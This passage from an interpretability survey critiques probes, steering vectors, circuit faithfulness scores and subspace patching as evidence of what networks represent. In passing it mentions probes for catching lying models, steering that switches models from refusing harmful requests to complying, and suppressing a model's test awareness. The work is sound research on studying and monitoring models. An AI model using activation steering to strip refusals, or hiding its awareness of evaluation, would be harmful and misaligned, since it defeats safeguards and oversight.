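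The same study used the models' own answers to the question about truthfulness as a baseline. These answers had a median AUROC of 0.91 and caught 39% of lies, almost exactly the same as the probe. On these models, the probe added little to simply asking. It might still be more useful on a model that lies consistently when questioned, but researchers don't yet have examples of the highly capable misaligned models they most want to catch.

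## Steering and editing success as evidence of meaning

Steering seems to provide the evidence of use that probe accuracy can't. While a language model processes a prompt, the researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets the strength. The later layers then run as usual.

Researchers usually get v from a difference of means. They collect texts that show a concept, such as formal writing, and texts that don't, and compute

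v = (average h over texts with the concept) − (average h over texts without it)

On multiple-choice questions, researchers measure how far steering shifts the model's preference toward the answer that fits the concept. For free text, a classifier or another language model rates how strongly the text expresses the concept. Researchers also have to check that the text still makes sense, because a large steering strength α can turn it into nonsense.

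*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic infer that a vector represents the concept it changes in the output. To check their labels for SAE directions, the researchers turn individual directions up or down "to see if they changed model outputs in intuitive ways". Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic effect on Llama 3.1, but found that it was sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

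Better tuning might fix that fragility, but the inference has a deeper weakness because very different vectors can have the same effect on the output.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the later layers compute a formality score equal to the first coordinate. The current activation is (2, 1, 4), so the score is 2.

| Vector added | New activation | Formality score |
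|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 4) | 3 |
| (1, 5, 0) | (3, 6, 4) | 3 |
| (1, −5, 0) | (3, −4, 4) | 3 |

The three vectors steer identically at every strength, even though the last two point in nearly opposite directions, 157 degrees apart. A difference of means could easily produce (1, 5, 0). For example, if the second coordinate tracks text length and the formal examples happen to be longer, v includes the length difference. A researcher who saw that v makes the text more formal might then conclude that the network represents formality mostly along the second coordinate, which has no effect on formality.

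Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general version. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output scores is roughly

output(h + αv) ≈ output(h) + αJv

where the matrix J records how fast each output score changes with each coordinate of h. If J sends some vector v₀ to zero, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. Their proposition is that, within this approximation, every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions. Output alone can't identify which one the network uses.

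The proposition requires directions that have exactly zero effect on the output, and a real network may not have any. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have one for the next. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there is room for many such directions because the activations vary along few dimensions, 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But they estimated this from 200 prompts, and with one activation per prompt the estimate couldn't have exceeded 199. Changing the activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could also affect the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that don't affect the output.

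Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed the steering vector v for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added to v a random vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and compared the resulting text with text steered by v alone on 100 new prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

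They also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were 123 degrees apart, but d was only 0.19. The small d would mean little if neither vector changed the sentiment much, so here too we need to compare each vector's effect with no steering.

The random additions look less harmless in another of their tests. When the added vector was as long as v, it moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as much as steering did. So these directions did affect the output, even if the trait classifiers barely detected the change. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the additions moved the scores less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length did, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector,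 so we'd expect a ratio of roughly 0.71 from geometry alone. All five ratios for Qwen are close to that. In a further test, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise increases the standard deviation, which would normally make d smaller.

The experiments therefore support only the weaker claim that quite different vectors can change a trait by similar amounts while changing the output in other ways. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found something similar with ordinary steering vectors, which he computed for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat using seven styles of training prompt. For the same behaviour, different styles gave vectors with clearly different directions, but the vectors performed about equally well.

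One could reply that researchers don't choose v by its effect alone. A difference of means also describes where the activations for formal and informal texts differ, so a v that both separates the texts and steers the output has two kinds of evidence. Requiring both rules out many arbitrary vectors, including most random ones, but it doesn't rule out (1, 5, 0) in the three-coordinate example.

### Random directions that seem to work

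Random directions are the obvious control for steering, and how often they succeed depends heavily on the criterion for success. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used steering to label SAE directions in Gemma-3-4B-IT for *Many Are My Names*, a study of how the model represents its default assistant character and the personas it plays. They steered each direction up and down on 12 prompts, which gave 72 outputs in six groups of 12. A language model then described the most coherent change it could find and marked the outputs that showed it. A direction passed if at least two groups each had at least 10 outputs that showed the change.

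The researchers put 50 random directions per layer through the same test, scaled to match the real ones. Of these, 72% passed at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge about which outputs showed a given change, so the effects were not just errors by the judge. A large enough push in almost any direction changes the text somehow, and a judge asked to find a pattern will often find one. Some random directions made the text consistently "melancholic" or "atmospheric".

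Passing was therefore weak evidence that a direction meant anything, but the real and random directions that passed did differ in their effects. Between 69% and 85% of the random ones had effects too weak or inconsistent to classify, compared with 21% to 26% of the real ones. None of the random directions made a persona act like the assistant, the effect that matters most for the study's conclusions. That effect was also rare among the real directions, at 7%, 2% and 1% of those kept at the three layers. At the same rates, the random directions would have produced only three or four cases in total, so finding none suggests a difference but doesn't establish one.

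Random directions do much worse when researchers fix the target behaviour in advance. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. Rotating within a plane built from the difference between harmful and harmless requests moved models from refusing harmful requests to complying and back again as the angle changed. Rotating within a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models. A random push can easily change something about the text without changing refusal, so the two studies don't conflict.

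Even with a fixed target, random directions can succeed if the researcher has enough freedom in how to apply them. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered models toward 11 behaviours, such as writing C++ or reasoning step by step. They compared a fixed steering strength α with one computed from the current activation using weights learned from ten example answers. The table gives the average success rate for two of their four models.

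| Direction | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed α | Qwen2.5-7B, learned α | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed α | Llama-3.1-8B, learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | 65.1% | 86.5% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| Random | 32.0% | 72.4% | 24.7% | 63.1% |
| A single neuron | 29.0% | 64.0% | 19.3% | 67.2% |

On Qwen, a random direction with a learned strength did better than the probe's direction with a fixed strength. The random direction contains no information about C++ or step-by-step reasoning, so the learned strengths must supply it by determining when and how strongly to steer at each layer. A high success rate in this setup is therefore evidence about the whole intervention, and only the difference in success between the probe's direction and the random one is evidence about the direction itself.

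A single random direction isn't enough to measure that gap. Jung and colleagues also tried to steer the stories in their study toward or away from social events. At the two strengths where steering worked both ways, their one random direction lowered the share of such events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The intended directions had much larger effects, but another random direction might have raised the share instead.

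### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

If v points from texts without a concept toward texts with it, adding v should produce more of the concept. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found vectors that produce less of the concept when added. They computed a difference of means for each attention head, a unit within a layer that moves information between tokens. They tested three models on five concepts: truthfulness, refusal, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring short-term rewards) and corrigibility (accepting correction).

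They first kept the heads whose vectors detected the concept with an AUROC above 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness. They then steered each head separately at more than 40 strengths and discarded those that broke the model's answers. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they found at least three vectors that reliably suppressed the concept when added and promoted it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.97, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the steering strength α rose.

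Torop and colleagues picked the clearest cases on one set of questions and confirmed them on another, so these cases aren't flukes. Because the cases were selected, they don't show how common such vectors are, though another experiment suggests they aren't rare. A popular steering method takes the heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all in the concept's direction. When Torop and colleagues reversed the push for the heads they predicted to be inverted, results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

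They made those predictions without generating any text. Adding an ordinary vector makes later heads that detect the concept respond as if there were more of it, while adding an inverted vector makes them respond as if it were absent. This difference distinguished the two kinds of vector with an AUROC of 0.91. Torop and colleagues don't establish why the inversion happens, though a head that responds to a concept by damping it in later layers would produce the same pattern.

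An inverted vector makes it hard to tell which direction represents the concept. Probing identifies v, while the steering test supports −v. If the head does damp the concept, both results are misleading, because the head reacts to the concept rather than producing it.

A direction can also separate texts well without steering the model's output at all. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied prompts with one-token answers. He applied the model's output layer directly to intermediate activations to measure whether they already pointed toward the right answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the accuracy of this method predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe could predict the next item in a sequence with 91% accuracy at layer 5, but the output layer got none right until layer 18. Steering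 worked only in the late layers. So the information may still be present when steering fails, since the failure shows only that adding this vector didn't push the output toward the right token.

Two studies disagree about whether better separation between two groups of activations makes for better steering, but they measured separation differently. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) used the size of the gap between the groups and found no relationship across 50 behaviours. Braun measured how cleanly the groups separate, which also depends on how spread out each group is, and found that better-separated behaviours were easier to steer reliably.

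Some directions that steer well are poor detectors. Hsu and colleagues also trained directions with two standard fine-tuning methods, LoRA and ReFT. In most comparisons with a fixed α, these steered about as well as the probes' directions or better. As detectors, they averaged 68% to 74% accuracy across layers, compared with 66% to 68% for random directions and 93% to 97% for the probes'.

### Vectors that push a label

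Billa's result suggests that steering often works by pushing the output toward particular tokens, which is a problem if researchers take success as evidence that they have repaired the model's reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested whether a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, could tell entailment from contradiction. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to herself". The model answered "entailment" every time, so it got all 4,957 contradictions wrong.

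Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average activation on items it answered wrongly from its average on items it answered correctly. Adding the resulting vector in a late layer, only on items that involved contradictions, raised accuracy on those items to 100%, which is a complete repair by the usual standard.

But the model had been right only when the answer was "entailment". The two groups of activations therefore differed in their labels as well as in whether the model had succeeded, so the vector might simply switch the model's answer from one label to the other. Yuan and Vlachos tested this by applying the vector to 500 items with rules the model already handled correctly. A repaired model should still get these right, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model labeled 298 true entailments as contradictions.

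They then added a constant directly to the output scores of the two labels. This gave exactly the same accuracy as steering on the original task and three other reasoning benchmarks. They had tuned the constant to match the vector's effect, which makes the match less surprising. A test of timing is more convincing. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label, and adding the vector only at the label fixed every contradiction, while adding it only during the reasoning fixed none.

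Yuan and Vlachos say that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the rules the model already knew, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. When they steered every item, accuracy was 100% at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and collapsed only at 1.5, the strength they chose. Their results support the claim of damage well at 1.5 but less clearly at lower strengths.

Changing the answer labels can also test whether a steering vector pushes a model toward a particular label. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured how much more a steering vector shifted a model's answers than random vectors of the same length did. The standardized effect was 4.94 with the original labels, about zero with the labels reversed, 5.49 when the model gave the answer directly, and 4.71 with opaque labels. Reversing the labels should have reversed the effect if the vectors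 pushed only toward a label, and should have left it unchanged if they pushed only toward the answer's meaning. An effect near zero would make sense if they did both and the two pushes cancelled out.

### Editing facts and finding where they are stored

Researchers make a similar inference when they edit a model's weights. If changing the weights at one layer changes a fact in the model's output, that layer seems to be where the model stores the fact. To locate facts, researchers use a form of patching called causal tracing. They first corrupt the model's representation of the subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model no longer completes the sentence with "Paris". They then restore the original activation at one layer and position and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" comes back. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to rewrite weights at layers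 that tracing had picked out. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared how strongly tracing implicated a layer with how well an edit at that layer inserted a new fact, and found a correlation close to zero. If edits succeeded because they reached the place where the fact is stored, they should have worked best where the tracing effect was largest. This lack of correlation held for ROME, for a related method called MEMIT and for ordinary fine-tuning, as well as for other localization methods, models, datasets and measures of success.

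This doesn't refute causal tracing, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* still calls a reasonable way to locate information. Tracing identifies which activations are enough to restore the original answer, while editing shows where a change in the weights can replace it. A transformer passes information forward through many layers, so an edit at layer 5 might insert "Rome" early enough for every later layer to use it, even if "Paris" normally comes from layer 15. Tracing could therefore be right about layer 15, but the success of ROME's edits can't be the evidence for it, because edits also succeed in places that tracing doesn't favour.

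Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, point out that a poor edit can fail even in the right place, which complicates comparisons between locations. They adapted methods for aligning language models to search for the best possible edit at each location. In their example, the evidence for a particular location looked strong until they optimized edits at random locations and found that these could work as well as aligning the entire model. They conclude that a successful local edit by itself provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour. As with the learned strengths of Hsu and colleagues, a sufficiently flexible intervention can succeed almost wherever researchers apply it. There would still be some evidence for a location if the best edit there worked and the best edits at comparable random locations didn't.

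### Controls for steering claims

Researchers now have a reasonable set of controls for steering, and difference-of-means vectors can pass demanding versions of them. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared such vectors with three kinds of control:

- random vectors of the same length, which show whether any push of that size would work
- vectors computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled
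- vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount

The learned vectors shifted behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. The last control is especially useful because two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The study concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but that this doesn't show the direction is the only representation of the behaviour.

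Shuffled labels can fail as a control. When Yuan and Vlachos shuffled which items counted as successes, the resulting vector still flipped every answer to "contradiction", while random vectors of the same length had no effect. The two groups in a random split probably still differ mostly along the direction in which the examples vary most, which in their data was the label. They also rescaled every vector to the same length before adding it, so even a small difference between the groups could have a large effect.

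Their checklist for steering studies adds tests of specificity and transfer. They recommend applying the vector to every input, including tasks the model already does well, and reporting how the distribution of answers changes. They also recommend comparing the vector with a constant added to the output scores, and checking how closely the vector lines up with the output directions for the answer words when the weights are available. Torop and colleagues' results are a good reason to also test both signs of the vector.

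A vector that passes all these checks affects the chosen behaviour in a way that other vectors of similar size usually don't, and it does more than favour one answer word. The later layers must therefore respond to at least some component of the vector in a way that affects the behaviour. This is often enough for practical purposes, as when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested and checked whether it still behaved well.

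Successful steering with a vector v isn't enough to show that the network uses v when nobody is steering it. Danilov and colleagues, for example, pushed each direction at twice its peak activation, which may put the network in a state that it never reaches without steering. To learn about ordinary processing, researchers need to check whether the activations vary along v when the concept is present, and whether the behaviour suffers when they remove that variation. Patching helps avoid unnatural states because it inserts activations from real runs, although patching only a subspace of an activation can still produce combinations that never occur naturally.

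## Ablation and patching scores for circuits and subspaces

A proposed circuit is a stronger claim than most steering studies make, because it specifies which parts of a network produce a behaviour when nobody is intervening. Researchers usually test it by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

### How researchers score a circuit

The most studied circuit is the one proposed for how GPT-2 small, an early language model, performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit is a set of attention heads and connections that researchers picked out by hand.

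To score a circuit, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and lets the circuit's components compute as usual, but ablates all other components by replacing their activations with zeros, averages, or activations from a different prompt (called resampling). For IOI, the different prompt might be the same sentence with three other names.

The researcher then compares the output with that of the full model. One common measure uses logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities:

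circuit score = (logit of right name − logit of wrong name, circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

If the full model puts "Mary" 3.5 above "John" and the circuit alone puts it 2.8 above, the score is 80%. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

KL = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

where p(t) is the full model's probability for token t and q(t) is the circuit's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical.

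Researchers usually call this kind of score "faithfulness", but it is only a proxy. It measures whether the outputs match after an ablation, and a circuit can match them without being what the intact network relies on. In the earlier example of two components that each copy the same input, a circuit with only one of them gets a perfect score. The full network also gets a perfect score, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. Joshi and colleagues argue that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the tested prompts, but not that the mechanism is in that one place.

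A score above 100% isn't better than a score of 100%, which is a perfect match. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a score of 3.48, or 348%, probably because the circuit left out many of the features that push the output the other way.

### Small choices that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices researchers must make before scoring a circuit. These include whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what to replace the ablated activations with, and whether to treat each token position separately. Seven earlier studies each made a different combination of these choices.

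The original study of the IOI circuit reported a score of 87%. It ablated whole components, replaced their activations with averages, and kept each component only at the token positions where the circuit was supposed to use it. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%. The difference matters because the circuit's discoverers had described it as a set of connections, so the second test fits their hypothesis better. Scores were lower when activations were resampled instead of averaged, and when the ablation covered every token position.

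The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. The ratio of the averages is 2/2.5, or 80%. But the circuit scores 50% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and the average of those is 125%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores for the real circuit. That circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

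Some of this sensitivity reflects real differences in what the tests measure. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings are known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every prompt. Resampling replaces that information with an identical copy, so the circuit works without the connection, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the circuit must include the connection. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network because they used resampling while the answer key was based on zeros. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

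Two researchers could disagree about a circuit without either being wrong, as long as they say which ablation they mean. For IOI, setting activations to zero tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all, while replacing them with averages tests for one that only chooses between names. Differences caused by the order of averaging can't be defended this way, because the order changes the score without changing anything in the network.

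### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A score could be sensitive to all these choices and still rank circuits correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores do rank circuits correctly. They used four tasks, including IOI, on pretrained language models and ten on InterpBench, a set of small networks built to carry out known computations. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a bigger circuit would usually preserve more of the behaviour.

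Each circuit got two scores. The first, F, is the usual kind, the negative of the average KL divergence on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. The second, Q, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts where the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. (On Greater-Than, a task about completing a range of years, Q is the share of answers in which the second year comes after the first.) Geng and colleagues always measured Q with resampling, whatever replacement they used for F. They call a pair misranked if

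Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

where B is the circuit that better reproduces the full model's answers on the held-out prompts and W is the worse one.

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by replacing some of a known circuit's components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside it. They used no search algorithm, so any misranking had to come from the scores. With resampling, F misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on the language model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. On Greater-Than, the rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros, which is slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher F had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower on average. But when they compared the original IOI circuit with altered versions, zeros did better than averages, and F misranked 3.9% of pairs instead of 33.9%.

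They then ran four algorithms that search for circuits automatically. ACDC tests connections by patching them, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same algorithm on the language model tasks, with the average loss in Q in brackets.

| Algorithm | F with resampling | F with averages | F with zeros |
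|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The misranking rates under resampling are high, at 13.2% to 24.4%, but the losses are small. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one or two points is about three to six answers out of 300. Some of these misrankings could be sampling noise in Q. Among the circuits made by swapping components, only 333 of the 2,879 misrankings under resampling led to a loss of at least five points on the language model tasks, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 with zeros. The evidence against scoring circuits with zeros is therefore much stronger than the evidence against resampling.

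Changing the score's formula didn't help much. Across the four algorithms, the KL score misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences and 17.6% for one based on probability differences.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside the circuit still take inputs from outside it, so replacing the outside signals also changes what the circuit computes. A circuit might score well because it is robust to the replacements rather than because it is closer to what the full model does.

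To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts, with a loss in Q of at least half a point. They restored the full model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and rescored both circuits. For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of connections on the validation prompts, then checked whether the successful sets still corrected the ranking on the held-out prompts. Restoring these signals reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

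The result shows that the replacements can determine which circuit ranks higher. But 50 attempts is a lot, and when two circuits have similar scores, almost any change might reverse their order. A useful control would be to make the same number of attempts on correctly ranked pairs and measure how often the ranking becomes wrong. Geng and colleagues also selected the 100 cases, so the 96% doesn't estimate the share of all misrankings that have this cause.

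Another problem is that Q is itself measured under ablation. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, so they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, but not a failure to rank them by mechanism. They defend Q by noting that the known circuits in InterpBench score between 97% and 100%, and that Q generally falls as they swap out more components. On one language model task, however, the published circuit has a Q of only 34%, and circuits from two of the algorithms average more than a point higher.

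The work by Miller and colleagues also makes the Greater-Than jump look less surprising. The jump compares F under zero ablation with Q under resampling, and these two ablations can require different circuits. If a circuit includes the parts that supply constant information, its higher score under zero ablation might be justified, even though those parts are unnecessary under resampling. The jump is still a good reason not to assume that a circuit chosen with one kind of ablation will do well with another.

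### Patching a single direction

A circuit usually consists of whole components, but researchers often want to know which direction in a component's activation carries a piece of information. They can test a direction by patching only the part of the activation that lies along it. If v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

where h_base comes from the prompt being run and h_source from another prompt. In distributed alignment search (DAS), a researcher learns v by training it to make the patch change the output in the intended way.

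Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can succeed through a direction that the network normally leaves unused. Their example is a network that just copies its input x. It has three hidden units with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1:

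| Direction patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second units, equally | (3, 2, 1) | 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 |

Both patches make the network behave as if its input were 5. The second patch takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and moves it into the second unit, which the network never uses on its own. Patching either unit alone would not give this result. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries x.

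Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, so that patching it would make the model choose the wrong name. Their main measure is the percentage by which the patch reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
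|---|---|---|
| One whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

An MLP layer processes each token separately, and the residual stream is the running total that every layer adds to. Patching one direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, which is strange because patching the whole layer has almost none. This can happen by accident because the layer computes 3,072 numbers internally but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues argue that the same accident explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. The residual stream result shows that patching a direction can also work as intended.

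### The reply and what remains in dispute

Some of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights cancel out, so a good direction will often include a part with no effect on the output. If so, a direction that loses its effect when a researcher removes that part isn't necessarily false.

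Wu and colleagues try to show this with the copying network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. When they patch from 5 into 1 along the second part, the output is only 1.8. The patch has kept 20% of its effect, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine.

That figure comes from using (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of only about 0.45, but the patching formula needs a direction of length 1. Rescaled to length 1, the direction gives an activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite. The misleading diagonal direction leaves the same remainder after rescaling and so also keeps its full effect, which means the test can't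 distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. If we describe the copying network's hidden layer with rotated axes, the diagonal direction plays the role of the third unit. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. The patch changed the answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything in the MLP layer. They add that a large percentage reduction in logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a single direction that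 consistently removes almost half the model's preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The model's average logit difference was about 3.5, so their reductions weren't trivial in this way.

Researchers agree that these patches change the output, but they disagree about whether a direction with that effect belongs in a description of the network. The best evidence that this direction doesn't belong is probably that patching the whole layer fails. If the layer carried the order of the names, copying the entire layer should pass that information on. The alternative explanation is that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

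### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can also test a claim about a whole algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model adds two-digit numbers by adding the ones digits, adding the tens digits, and computing a carry of 1 or 0. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1, and for 18 + 11 it is 0. If the second sum's carry replaced the first's, the algorithm would output 81 instead of 91. The researcher takes the activations thought to represent the carry in the model's run on 18 + 11, patches them into its run on 27 + 64, and checks whether the model also outputs 81. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

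The carry might not be stored in a single neuron, so the researcher first applies an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. The patch replaces some of these coordinates, and the map's inverse converts the result back to the original ones. In DAS the map is a rotation learned from examples of what the algorithm would output, so a high IIA could reflect the learned map as well as the network.

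Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the map, IIA can always be perfect. Their theorem covers any algorithm for a task and any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always give different activations, in every layer
- in every layer, some activation would produce each possible output
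- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order of layers, to match the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

The second and third conditions explain most of the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can compute the carry from that activation, even if the network never does. If the network is able to output the algorithm's answer, the map can then produce an activation that makes it do so.

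The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. On a yes-no task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, they reached an IIA above 80% on a small network with random weights. On the IOI task, they reached 100% on untrained Pythia language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task, so the results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that they can. They also show that a network can get a perfect IIA for an algorithm without using it to solve the task.

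Flexible maps don't always succeed. For one algorithm on the equality task, IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. On IOI, a map trained with one set of names did badly on sentences with different names. Testing on new names is a useful check, like control tasks for probes, because it can expose a map that has memorized its training examples.

Restricting the maps to simple ones leaves less room for the map itself to learn the task. On the largest Pythia model, a complex map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while a linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task. But some networks do seem to encode information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the feature is linear, and otherwise see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity. They admit they can't formally justify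 the intuition that the linear result is more believable. The linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) confirm that suspicion in *Parasite Features*. They trained maps to match an algorithm in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, a rule English does not have. Rotations had some success, and a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates strongly affected the verb in Pythia-1b.

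For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 for "man" and −1 for "woman". The second coordinate is 0.5 for both, and the model predicts "is" when this second coordinate is positive and "are" when it is negative. Patching the diagonal direction from "woman" into "man" turns (1, 0.5) into (0, −0.5), so the model predicts "are". The patch lets the difference in the first coordinate change the second, which controls the output. This resembles the copying network, except that the model may use both coordinates for other purposes, so looking for unused directions may not expose the problem.

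Sutter, Yao and colleagues use this to take a position between the two sides of the earlier dispute. They think a patch is misleading when it joins two directions that are causally unrelated in the network, and they don't consider a direction suspect just because it has no effect on the output. Their view fits the gender example well, but they concede that "unrelated" is hard to define in general.

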